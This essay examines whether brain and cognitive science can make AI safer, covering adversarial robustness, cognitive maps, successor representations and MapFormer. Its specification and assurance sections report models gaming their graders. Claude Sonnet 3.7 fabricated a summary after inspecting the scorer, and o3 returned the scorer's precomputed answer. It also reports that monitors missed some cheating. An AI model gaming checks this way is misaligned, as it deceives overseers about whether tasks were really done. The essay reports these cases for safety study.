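# Can neuroscience and cognitive science guide the design of safe AI?

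## How brain science might guide AI design

Neuroscience studies brains and nervous systems. Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that takes in, stores and transforms information, largely through experiments on what people perceive, remember and decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) has taken ideas from both. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault names four of them: artificial neurons that respond to particular combinations of inputs, representations spread over many units, the convolutional networks that recognise images, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Most of this borrowing made AI more capable. Mineault's essay proposes using brain science to make AI safer as well.

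Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans, the only agents known to have general intelligence, can cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. If these abilities come from the brain's architecture and ways of learning, engineers who understood both might build the same abilities into machines. The paper recommends copying only particular traits, since people also wage war and misjudge one another. *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, a paper from the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, describes alignment (getting AI systems to act consistently with human values) as an urgent problem that is still poorly understood.

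### Looking inside an artificial network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The numbers the units produce are the network's *activations*. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly measures how far the output is from a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and their basic training consists of predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text.

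AI models learn their weights through training, and developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what an artificial network computes internally, and how, in terms people can check.

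Much of that study is a search for representations. A *representation* is a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial network, that carries information about something and is used by the rest of the system. A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera feeds images to a network that drives the motors, and activations inside the network encode the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. This example meets only part of the definition, because Li and colleagues require the network to represent the present state of the room but leave the effects of actions to later work. They also don't infer a world model from good performance alone. A program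 could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say it had a model of the game.

Researchers therefore look at the activations themselves. A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For the vacuum cleaner, a researcher would record the activations on many drives, note the robot's true position at each moment, and fit a simple formula that predicts the position from the activations. If the formula also works on new drives, the activations contain the position. This doesn't show that the network uses that information, however. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes detect correlations, not causes. To find out, a researcher needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity or parts to see what depends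 on them. The researcher could alter the activations so that the probe reads "by the sofa" when the robot is at the door, and watch whether the robot steers as if it were by the sofa.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

"Safe" is too broad a word to test a proposal against. By 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind had divided safety problems into robustness and specification, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for both. A 2018 DeepMind framework added assurance as a third category, and Mineault and colleagues adopt all three.

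*Robustness* is acceptable behaviour on inputs that are hostile or unlike the training data. Mineault's example is a photograph of his chihuahua, which an image-recognition network labels correctly. After he adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern of noise that a person cannot see, the network confidently labels the dog a microwave. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Similar attacks work on language models and on KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models that handle both pictures and text remain vulnerable. Unusual inputs can also occur without an attacker. Mineault and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that meets a broken traffic light in a snowstorm just as a child runs into the road.

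A *specification* is a statement, in rewards, examples or words, of what an AI system is meant to do. It fails when a system can satisfy it without doing what its writers meant. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a batch of tasks in separate files, one of which was empty. The models had information showing that the scoring program would check only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, opened the scoring program, and then made up a summary in the correct format. Every leading model tested exploited its instructions some of the time in most of the study's eight settings.

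METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that this behaviour comes from a poor understanding of what people want. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program. Instead of doing the computation, o3's program found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out. When METR then asked o3 whether this plan kept to the user's intention, it answered no in all ten trials. On other tasks o3 reliably answered yes, so the finding is not uniform. Still, a brain-inspired remedy that only improves how a model represents human intentions would not fix cases like the first one.

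*Assurance* means being able to verify that a system works as intended, and interpretability is one way to do this. METR's work also provides an example of assurance failing. METR looked for cheating by flagging runs with suspiciously high scores and by having a second model read the records of each run. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, both methods caught the same two cases of cheating. The second model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one more. METR concluded that it might have seriously undercounted the cheating.

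### Marr's levels

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses to solve that problem. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats Marr's example of a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Its algorithm might be to add column by column and carry the tens, and either gears or a chip might carry out those steps.

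A language model can solve a problem with a different algorithm from the one taught in school. TechSpot reports that when Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one part of the network working towards an approximate total and another dealing with the final digits. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we understand the machinery such systems run on very well, but understand the procedure behind their decisions much less well.

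Anyone who wants to learn from the brain has to choose which of these levels to copy. Mineault and colleagues do not commit to one. Simulating a whole brain down to its cells is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. Imitating only the brain's goals or algorithms would take less computing power, but it may leave out details that robustness depends on, and nobody yet knows which details those are.

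### Four things to borrow

Brain science can offer AI a *design* (a structure, an algorithm or a learning goal). It can also provide *training data*, such as recordings of neurons or measurements of human behaviour. *Methods of inspection* developed for brains or minds can be applied to artificial networks. And if future AI works much as brains do, knowledge of brains can help *forecast* its hazards.

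The proposals in the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues can be sorted this way fairly easily, though the roadmap does not do so itself. Mineault and colleagues posted the first version, with seven proposals, in November 2024. A revised version adds an eighth, the evolutionary curriculum, and a co-author, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The right-hand column of the table follows the roadmap, which uses "simulation" for attempts to emulate a mind along with all of its safety-relevant properties. These attempts would bear on robustness, specification and assurance at once.

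| Proposal | What it borrows | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems: train a model to predict neurons' responses, find out how it stays robust, reuse the solution | Data, then a design | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins: train models on brain activity and behaviour and give them simulated bodies | Training data | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models from measured wiring and activity | A design, copied in full | Simulation |
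| Develop better cognitive architectures by scaling up models of human reasoning | A design | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Training data | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum that retraces natural evolution | A design for training | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions, the measures of error or reward that its learning improves | A design for goals | Specification |
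| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | A method of inspection | Assurance |

None of the eight is itself a forecast, though the chapter on loss functions discusses "brain-like" general AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed that idea furthest, with a theory that divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly innate part that supplies drives.

Mineault and colleagues specify each proposal, judge its likely effect on safety and its feasibility, and recommend further work. They focus on future AI agents that act on their own, and they write for neuroscientists and funders. The lead authors, Mineault and Zanichelli, work for the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, so it is unsurprising that the recommendations favour more neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals are embryonic and come from white papers, blog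 posts and short talks.

### Five premises

"Brains do this well, so AI should work like brains" leaves out most of the argument. To get from a fact about the brain to a safer design, one has to establish five things:

1. Brains or people have a property that designers want in AI.
2. An identified feature of the brain produces that property.
3. Engineers can build that feature into an artificial system.
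4. The feature produces the same property there.
5. It does so better than methods that owe nothing to the brain, and it adds more to safety than to capability.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and even the first can be less secure than it looks. People do not mistake the doctored chihuahua for a microwave, but the attacker calculated the noise to fool the network and kept it too faint for people to notice. People resist that attack partly because of how researchers define adversarial examples. A fair comparison would need attacks designed to fool human vision.

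Premise 2 is usually the hardest for neuroscience. Researchers have studied the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, for more than seventy years, and many consider it among the best-understood parts of the brain. Yet Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate by Olshausen and Field that 85 per cent of what it does remains unexplained. Training on brain recordings is attractive partly because the network might learn the useful feature from them even if nobody can identify it. This approach relies more heavily on premise 4, because without an identified feature, only a test of the finished system can show that the network learned anything useful from the recordings.

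The last premise could fail in two ways. A brain-derived technique may work but still be a worse choice than a cheaper one from ordinary engineering. It may also make a system more capable in general without making it safer. Mineault and colleagues similarly prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

A forecast needs premise 2, but instead of premises 3 to 5, it needs evidence that developers will build systems with the feature, whether or not the feature is good for anyone.

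Borrowing a method of inspection needs a shorter argument, because it doesn't depend on brains being safe or on the network resembling one. The method has to reveal something true about the artificial network, the finding has to help people verify or correct the system, and the method has to be worth using alongside other methods. Ku and colleagues describe a case in which R. Thomas McCoy and co-workers studied language models as cognitive scientists often study behaviour, by making predictions from the problem that has shaped a system. They reasoned from the training goal alone, without any premise about the brain, that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. They had GPT-4, a model released in 2023, count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer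 was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 turns up more often in writing.

Networks are also easier to study than brains. A researcher can read every activation, change any of them and rerun the same input, which makes it easier to catch a misleading method. Ku and colleagues compare the two fields' tools. Neuroscientists record single cells and switch neurons on and off with light, and interpretability researchers record artificial units and replace their activations.

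### A case: convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells fired when an edge at a certain angle appeared at a certain spot, while others fired for the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network modelled on these two kinds of cells, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, pools the results over neighbouring positions, and repeats the process in later layers to detect larger and more complex patterns.

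One desirable property is the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in view, which animals and people have (premise 1). Detectors repeated across the visual field and then pooled are a plausible source of this ability (2), and engineers could build them (3). The resulting networks recognised objects (4). In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet beat the hand-designed methods of its day by a wide margin in a contest on the ImageNet collection of photographs. This meets the first half of premise 5, although AlexNet also benefited from a large training set and fast graphics chips. AlexNet also resembled the cortex in a way its engineers had not built in. Nobody told it which patterns to detect, but Barez and colleagues recount that later inspection showed its early layers had learned to detect edges.

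The argument fails when the desired property is resistance to small hostile changes. People have this resistance, subject to the reservation about fair contests, and convolutional networks share the brain's repeated and pooled detectors. Yet ResNet-50, the network that mislabelled a chihuahua as a microwave after such a change, is convolutional, so the design carried over a capability from the brain without this safety property. The argument therefore breaks at premise 4. This also casts doubt on premise 2, because repeated and pooled detectors are not enough to give a network the protection that human vision has.

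A possible explanation, which Mineault and colleagues take from earlier work, is that images contain two kinds of useful cue. Robust cues, perhaps the shape of an ear, still predict the right label when the image changes slightly. Fragile cues predict it equally well on ordinary images but fail under slight changes. Fragile cues far outnumber robust ones, and training rewards accuracy on ordinary images, so a network comes to depend heavily on the fragile ones. On this account, the problem comes from which cues the network learns to use, and the copied wiring did not determine that.

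The best-known remedy, adversarial training, does not come from brain science. Developers attack the network while they train it and correct its mistakes on the attacked images. This helps, but it takes a lot of computing power. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, the most robust networks took about as much computing power to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and they were still less robust than people. One projection is that reaching human-level robustness on ImageNet this way would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than training GPT-4 did. A method based on the brain could therefore still be an improvement, and Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to test whether robustness could be transferred from neural recordings to a network. Any such method has to outperform adversarial training to satisfy premise 5.

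## Cognitive maps in animals and in AI designs

Animals and people can often reach a place by a route they have never taken. Psychologists explain this ability by a *cognitive map*, an internal representation of how places or states are related, which can be used to plan new routes and make new inferences. For example, a hotel guest might walk to breakfast every morning by turning left, going down the stairs and turning right. If she has memorised only this sequence, she won't know how to get there when the stairwell is locked. A list of associations (the stairs go with breakfast, the lift goes with the lobby) would help little, because it records neither direction nor distance. With a cognitive map of the building, she could work out that the lift at the far end of the corridor also leads to the breakfast room.

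*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cognitive map as roughly a world model of space. World models can cover much more than space. For example, a network that predicts that a dropped cup will break has a kind of world model, even if it represents no spatial layout. The book chapter *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) adds that a representation is a map only if its owner uses it to navigate and updates it. Such maps tend to be local. Most people can picture their own building and a museum they know well without having one map that joins the two.

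An AI network built around a cognitive map might cope better when its surroundings change, which would make it more robust. A person might also be able to look at the map, which would help with assurance.

### Tolman's mazes

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed that a rat in a maze learns links between stimuli and responses, and that food strengthens the links that lead to it. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought the rat's brain builds something more like a map of the whole maze.

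Tolman's first line of evidence was latent learning. In 1930 he and Honzik gave rats one run a day through a maze. One group found food at the end every day, while another found none until day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that the second group did as well as the first on day 12. These rats had evidently learned a good deal on the days without food, but used it only once there was food to reach.

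Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, ran a neater version in a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. During training the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty. The experimenters then made some of them hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse. The rats had stored the locations of the food and water separately from what they currently wanted.

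A rat could learn a chain of turns without being fed for it, so latent learning alone doesn't prove that the rats had a map. Detours are a harder test. Tolman and Honzik trained rats in a maze with three routes of different lengths to the same food. When the experimenters blocked the shortest route near its start, the rats took the second shortest. The two shorter routes shared their final stretch, and when the experimenters blocked that stretch, the rats went directly to the third route. A rat that had only ranked the routes by habit should have tried the second one first.

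The most famous of these experiments is also the least reliable. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats to cross a round table, follow a walled alley and then turn left, right and right again to reach food. After five training runs they blocked the alley and added 18 new paths radiating from the table. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that 36 per cent of the 53 rats that made a choice took the path leading straight towards the food, while only 9.5 per cent took one of the two paths nearest the old alley.

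Gentry, Brown and Kaplan repeated the experiment a year later in an almost identical maze. None of their rats took the short cut, even after nine more training trials, and 37.5 per cent initially took a path next to the alley. Birch and Korn also failed to reproduce Tolman's result in 1958. Tolman's version had a lamp near the food, and the rats may simply have walked towards it. Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested this idea on people in a virtual copy of the maze. With the lamp in place, 4 of 20 participants took the direct path, more than any other path. Under even lighting, only 1 of 20 did, while 7 took a path beside the old alley.

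Kim concludes that this maze gives stronger evidence for learned responses than for cognitive maps, though he does not reject cognitive maps in general. He points to a 2020 study in which bats flew home in straight lines along routes new to them, but allows that an unnoticed landmark might have guided them too. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that philosophers and psychologists badly distort what Tolman meant in his 1948 paper, which introduced the term, when they read it in light of later psychology. Anyone who cites the sun-shaped maze as proof that animals have the flexibility AI lacks is relying on an experiment that others could not repeat.

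### Place cells and grid cells

Brain recordings have given the idea better support than the maze experiments did. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported *place cells*, neurons in the rat's hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. One cell might fire at the start of a maze, another at the first fork and another at the second. In 1978 O'Keefe and Nadel used these cells as the basis for a theory that the hippocampus holds a literally spatial map.

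In 2005 Hafting and colleagues described *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Because the pattern repeats, a group of grid cells with the same spacing represents position as if space wrapped around, as in an old video game where a character who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. Spacing varies across the entorhinal cortex, so the brain has both coarse and fine grids. Other cells respond to head direction or distance from a wall.

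The grid system appears to support *path integration*, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a person roughly does when crossing a dark room. As an animal moves, activity in its hippocampus also represents places ahead of it, and when the animal rests, this activity traces paths through places elsewhere. Pezzulo and colleagues note that researchers have linked these sequences to planning and memory. They also stress that much of the system seems to be in place before the animal has explored anything, and that movement then aligns it with the world. An engineer who followed this example would build a frame for representing position into a network and let the network learn what is at each position.

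Recording a cell that fires at the second fork doesn't show that the rat uses that cell to choose its route, just as finding information in an artificial network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Maps of things other than places

Most tasks people want AI for don't involve navigation, so it matters whether the brain uses the same mechanisms for other tasks. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) trained rats to press a lever, which started a tone of changing pitch, and release the lever when the pitch reached a target. Some hippocampal and entorhinal neurons fired at particular pitches, including some that act as place cells or grid cells when the rat walks around.

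Researchers usually study people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and cannot pick out single cells, so they look for an indirect sign of a grid. A hexagonal lattice has axes 60 degrees apart, so the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle. In 2016 Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens taught people to link symbols with drawings of birds that differed in neck height and leg length. Every possible bird is a point in a two-dimensional "bird space", and a drawing that changes shape moves through that space. The researchers found the sixfold pattern in several brain regions. Pezzulo and colleagues describe similar results in macaques choosing between images that differed in the size and probability of a reward, and in people making inferences about fictional characters who differed in competence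 and popularity.

How much these studies prove depends on what counts as a map. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* points out that the same cells may take part in spatial and non-spatial tasks, as they do with pitch, without representing the two in the same format. Evidence of a hexagonal code goes further because it concerns the format. But a hexagonal grid is the most efficient code only when both dimensions matter equally, and there is no reason to expect that of necks and legs. The brain may therefore be using a spatial code where it isn't ideal.

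The experimenters also chose materials that fit on a plane. Distance in bird space works as it does on a floor: it is the same in both directions, and two short steps add up to a longer one. Causes and effects don't behave like that. The chapter describes a trade-off here, in which stretching the notion of a map to more kinds of content leaves fewer inferences that the map can guarantee. (Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces takes up the geometry of concepts more generally.)

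### The successor representation

Two formal accounts connect these findings to AI. Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation* in 1993 as a method for reinforcement learning. For each state, it stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. The *discount* sets how much less. With a discount of 0.5, a visit one step away counts for half, and one two steps away counts for a quarter.

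Suppose a corridor runs from A to B to C and ends at C. For an agent starting at A, the map gives A a weight of 1 and halves the weight with each step, so B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.25. These three numbers are A's row in the map. To find a state's value, the agent multiplies each number in that state's row by the reward at the corresponding place and adds the results.

| Starting at | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Worth if C holds a reward of 8 | Worth if B holds it instead |
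|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

When the reward moves from C to B, the value of A rises from 2 to 4, although no number in the map changes. This resembles what Spence and Lippitt's rats did when they became hungry or thirsty.

In general notation, let *T* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, γ the discount and *R* the rewards. Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, write the map *M* and the value *V* of a state *s* as

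*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …  and  *V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′),

where *I* stands for the present moment and the sum runs over all states *s*′. *T* is part of the first formula and *R* is not, so a change in the rewards leaves the map intact, while a change in the possible moves makes it wrong.

If the reward of 8 is back at C and a wall now separates B from C, every walk ends at B and A is worth nothing. The stored row for A is still 1, 0.5, 0.25, which gives A a value of 2, but the correct row is now 1, 0.5, 0. An agent that bumps into the wall can correct B's row immediately. A's row sums up walks made before the wall existed, so it stays wrong until the agent walks from A again or recalculates the whole map from a separate record of single steps. Tolman and Honzik's rats went directly to the third route, so they must have had more than a stored table of this kind.

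*T* also depends on what the agent usually does. Stoewer and colleagues used rewards to train a small network in a simulated maze. The map derived from the network gave the lowest weights to the side arms, which were a detour from the food. Such a map would show where the agent tends to go rather than where it could go.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in 2017 that place cells encode this kind of map. A cell that stands for C would fire weakly at A, more strongly at B and most strongly at C. They also proposed that grid cells correspond to the map's eigenvectors, the basic patterns that combine to reproduce the whole map. Stoewer and colleagues simulated a room of 100 squares and obtained firing patterns like those of place cells, and eigenvectors that look like grids. They also trained a network on a toy language of 40 words with three word-order rules. The network learned most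 of the structure but predicted that adjectives follow nouns, which none of the rules allowed.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

The successor representation has to be learned again in every new building. The *Tolman-Eichenbaum machine*, which Whittington and colleagues presented in 2019, carries knowledge from one building to the next by storing structure (how moves combine) separately from content (what is at each place).

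The model represents its current position as a pattern of numbers. Each action has its own matrix, a table of numbers that turns the pattern for one position into the pattern for the next. At every position, the model stores what it observes alongside the pattern. When a series of moves brings the pattern back to an earlier value, the memory returns the observation stored with it.

Suppose the model has learned in one building that a step north, then east, then south, then west leads back to the start. In a new building, it keeps the matrices but starts with an empty memory. On its first lap around four unfamiliar rooms, it can predict what it will find when it returns to the first room, because the four moves cancel out there too. A family tree can work the same way, with "mother of" and "sister of" in place of north and east. After learning how the relations combine in one family, the model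 could infer that a woman in another family is someone's aunt, even if that fact was never given to it.

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) identifies two obstacles to using the machine at scale. The machine's designers must specify the set of actions in advance, and it has to multiply its matrices one after another, whereas modern language models owe much of their size to hardware that processes all the words of a training text at once.

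### Clones and merged memories

An agent that sees only its immediate surroundings can also mistake one place for another, because different places can look alike. Dzhivelikian and Panov (2025), in *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories*, describe a floor with more squares than colours. An agent standing on red could be on any of several red squares, which they call *clones*.

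*Clone-structured graphs*, which George and colleagues published in 2021, give each observation several hidden states, one for each place where it might occur. Training alternates between estimating which hidden state the agent was in at each moment and adjusting the probabilities of moving between states to fit those estimates. The result is a graph of separate states joined by actions, which a person can draw to check whether the two red squares are in the right places. According to Rambaud and colleagues, the method shares the scaling problem of the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, and its separate states are poorly suited to continuous quantities such as head direction.

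In 2024 Dedieu, George and three colleagues worked with *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. They aimed to learn a map from a transformer's internal representations and use it for planning in environments that the agent only partly sees. Dzhivelikian and Panov see this work and the two earlier models as evidence that maps can arise from general learning rules that reduce uncertainty about the environment.

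Their own architecture, from October 2025, tries to do without training all the weights together on one overall error. They consider that implausible for a brain, where a connection can respond only to activity nearby. The architecture has two levels of memory:

1. The first level stores each walk exactly, as a chain of states. When the next colour differs from the stored prediction, it adds a new state.
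2. For groups of these states, the system computes a discounted forecast of the colours that lie ahead. The arithmetic is that of the successor representation, with colours in place of locations.
3. Two memories of the same square should lead to similar forecasts. The system therefore links groups with unusually similar forecasts to one second-level state, which comes to stand for a location.

The test environment was a 10 by 10 grid with ten floor colours, each on ten squares. A simulated agent took random walks of 50 steps from one corner, and the second level updated its groups after every ten walks. Merging by forecast predicted the next colour more accurately than merging at random or not merging, and produced a table of moves closer to the true layout. It was still less accurate than standard methods typically are in similar environments. Dzhivelikian and Panov attribute the shortfall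 to poor merges early in learning, which they say spoil later ones.

A person can inspect both levels and see which remembered moments the system treats as one place. The first level keeps the original walks, so in principle a person could undo a wrong merge. But the researchers used their own record of the agent's actual location at each moment to draw the second level as a map.

### MapFormer

MapFormer, from November 2025, is an attempt to build path integration into a transformer without giving up its speed. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, moves or objects. In a step called attention, it compares each token with earlier ones and draws information from those that match best. Attention ignores order, so designers have to supply each token's position. A common scheme, rotary encoding, rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that grows by a fixed amount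 from one token to the next. The angle therefore encodes only the token's place in the sequence.

In a MapFormer, the amount of rotation depends on the token, and the network learns it. The angle after *t* tokens is

θ = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ*),

where Δ is the movement that each token contributes and ω is a learned scale. Suppose "east" comes to add 10 degrees, "west" to subtract 10 and every object to add nothing. The network reads "east, lamp, east, chair, west". The running total is 10 degrees, as it was when the lamp appeared, so attention can go back to the lamp and predict it. A two-dimensional grid needs two such movement numbers, and the network uses several scales at once, rather as the entorhinal cortex has grids of different spacing.

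The network can calculate all the running totals in parallel because sums come out the same in any order. This works only where the order of moves makes no difference, as on a grid, where north then east leads to the same square as east then north. Order does matter in a family tree, since a mother's brother is a different relative from a brother's mother. MapFormers can learn family trees too, but they must then process the relations one at a time.

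Rambaud and colleagues built an episodic version, which keeps position separate from content, and a working-memory version, which mixes position into the representation of each token. In the main navigation task, the networks read alternating moves and objects on a grid 64 squares wide, with no indication of which tokens were moves. The objects were random, so a network could reliably predict one only when it returned to a square it had already visited, and the researchers scored only those returns. They then tested the networks on a smaller, fuller grid with shorter walks and on a larger, emptier one with longer walks.

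| Network | Accuracy as in training | Smaller, fuller grid | Larger, emptier grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encoding, four layers | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| MapFormer, working memory, one movement number | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MapFormer, working memory, two movement numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MapFormer, episodic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The MapFormers in the table have a single layer. The second row is the most informative, because the same design with only one movement number solved a one-dimensional version of the task but failed in two dimensions. Success evidently depended on whether the built-in structure matched the environment.

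The design also worked on tasks that don't involve space. One task was to copy a sequence but skip the blanks. With twice as many blanks as in training, the accuracy of the transformer with rotary encoding fell from 1.00 to 0.22, while both MapFormers stayed at 1.00. Two rival designs, which also adjust position according to the input, did equally well, so this result isn't specific to cognitive maps. Another task was to continue strings of nested round and square brackets. After training on strings of 32 symbols nested up to four deep, one-layer MapFormers remained accurate on strings four times as long and on brackets nested eight levels deeper, but the networks they were compared with did not.

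A researcher can plot the path that the network traces as it reads, which makes it unusually easy to see what the network has learned. In the navigation task, objects hardly moved the network's position, and opposite moves shifted it in opposite directions. In the bracket task, an opening bracket moved the position one way and the matching closing bracket moved it back. The two types of bracket pair moved it along perpendicular directions.

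For a test closer to ordinary use, Rambaud and colleagues trained a 12-layer MapFormer on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the network is choosing between. The MapFormer's perplexity was 18.79, about 2 per cent lower than the 19.14 of a comparable transformer. Preliminary results on a test of grammar showed no clear improvement, so better syntax probably doesn't explain the gain.

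### Can an overseer use the map?

The safety argument for an explicit map is that it would let an overseer see where an agent locates itself and where it intends to go. If a warehouse robot's map showed it in aisle 4 when it was actually in aisle 5, an operator could stop it before it reached for the wrong shelf.

The evidence is strongest for reading positions. A MapFormer uses the rotation that researchers plot to retrieve earlier observations, so the plot shows more than a correlation. A version that used only position solved the navigation task, while one that used only content scored 0.16. Matching a plotted position to a real-world location is harder. On a grid, researchers already know the true locations, as Dzhivelikian and Panov did when they labelled their clusters. An overseer needs the map most in unfamiliar surroundings, where those labels will not be available.

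Neither agent in the 2025 experiments chose its own moves, so neither design gives an overseer a plan to read. The navigation task supplied MapFormer with every step, and Dzhivelikian and Panov's agent moved at random. The 2024 work on transformers did aim at planning, again in settings where the agent has to work out which of several states it is in. A successor map does help an agent choose its moves, but it would mislead an overseer after a change like the wall in the corridor, and it reflects the agent's habits as well as the layout. Its advantage is that rewards are stored separately from the map, so a developer could change what the agent seeks without retraining its knowledge of the layout.

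It is also unclear what the map should contain when an agent does not move through physical space. An agent that writes software works with files, permissions, test results and instructions, which have no obvious equivalent of north and east. METR found that o3 had taken its answer from the scoring system, a part of the computer that the testers had not meant it to use. A map would have exposed this only if it included the scoring system and an overseer recognised what it meant for o3 to access it.

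The language test is the only large one among these experiments. It shows that a transformer with this kind of built-in position can learn from a substantial amount of text and predict slightly better than its rival, which is a gain in capability. Rambaud and colleagues drew their readable maps from the grid and bracket tasks but judged the language model by its predictions and grammar, so the test doesn't show whether that model's maps are readable. They describe the language training as modest in scale and say that limited computing power ruled out broader tests. They also don't know how much language models will be limited by the restriction to moves whose order makes no difference, and they suggest that reinforcement learning or world modelling might suit the design better.

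Engineers have built cognitive maps into AI systems (premise 3), and on small grids these maps let the systems handle larger and emptier surroundings than those in training (premise 4). Premise 5 remains open, since none of these experiments measured whether a map helps anyone prevent a mistake. A direct test would give overseers an agent that makes its own plans in a place they don't know, show its map to half of them, and count how many errors each group catches in time. The designs would also need some advantage over the easier option of looking for maps in ordinary networks that nobody designed to have them.

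## Whether trained networks contain cognitive maps

A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence might form a cognitive map. But people who say a network "has a map" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A network that predicts a taxi's next turn has a *decodable* map if a probe can recover the taxi's location from the network's activations on new journeys, and does so much better than a probe of an untrained network. The network *uses* the map if changing the encoded location changes the predicted turn as though the taxi had moved. The map is *coherent* if its parts are consistent with each other. Two routes to the same corner should then allow the same onward routes, and the network should still find a way when a road is closed. A network could have a decodable map without using it, or use one that is accurate only along familiar routes.

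### Othello boards and places on Earth

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and five co-workers trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was never given the board, but a non-linear probe accurately recovered the positions of the discs from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different position, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role.

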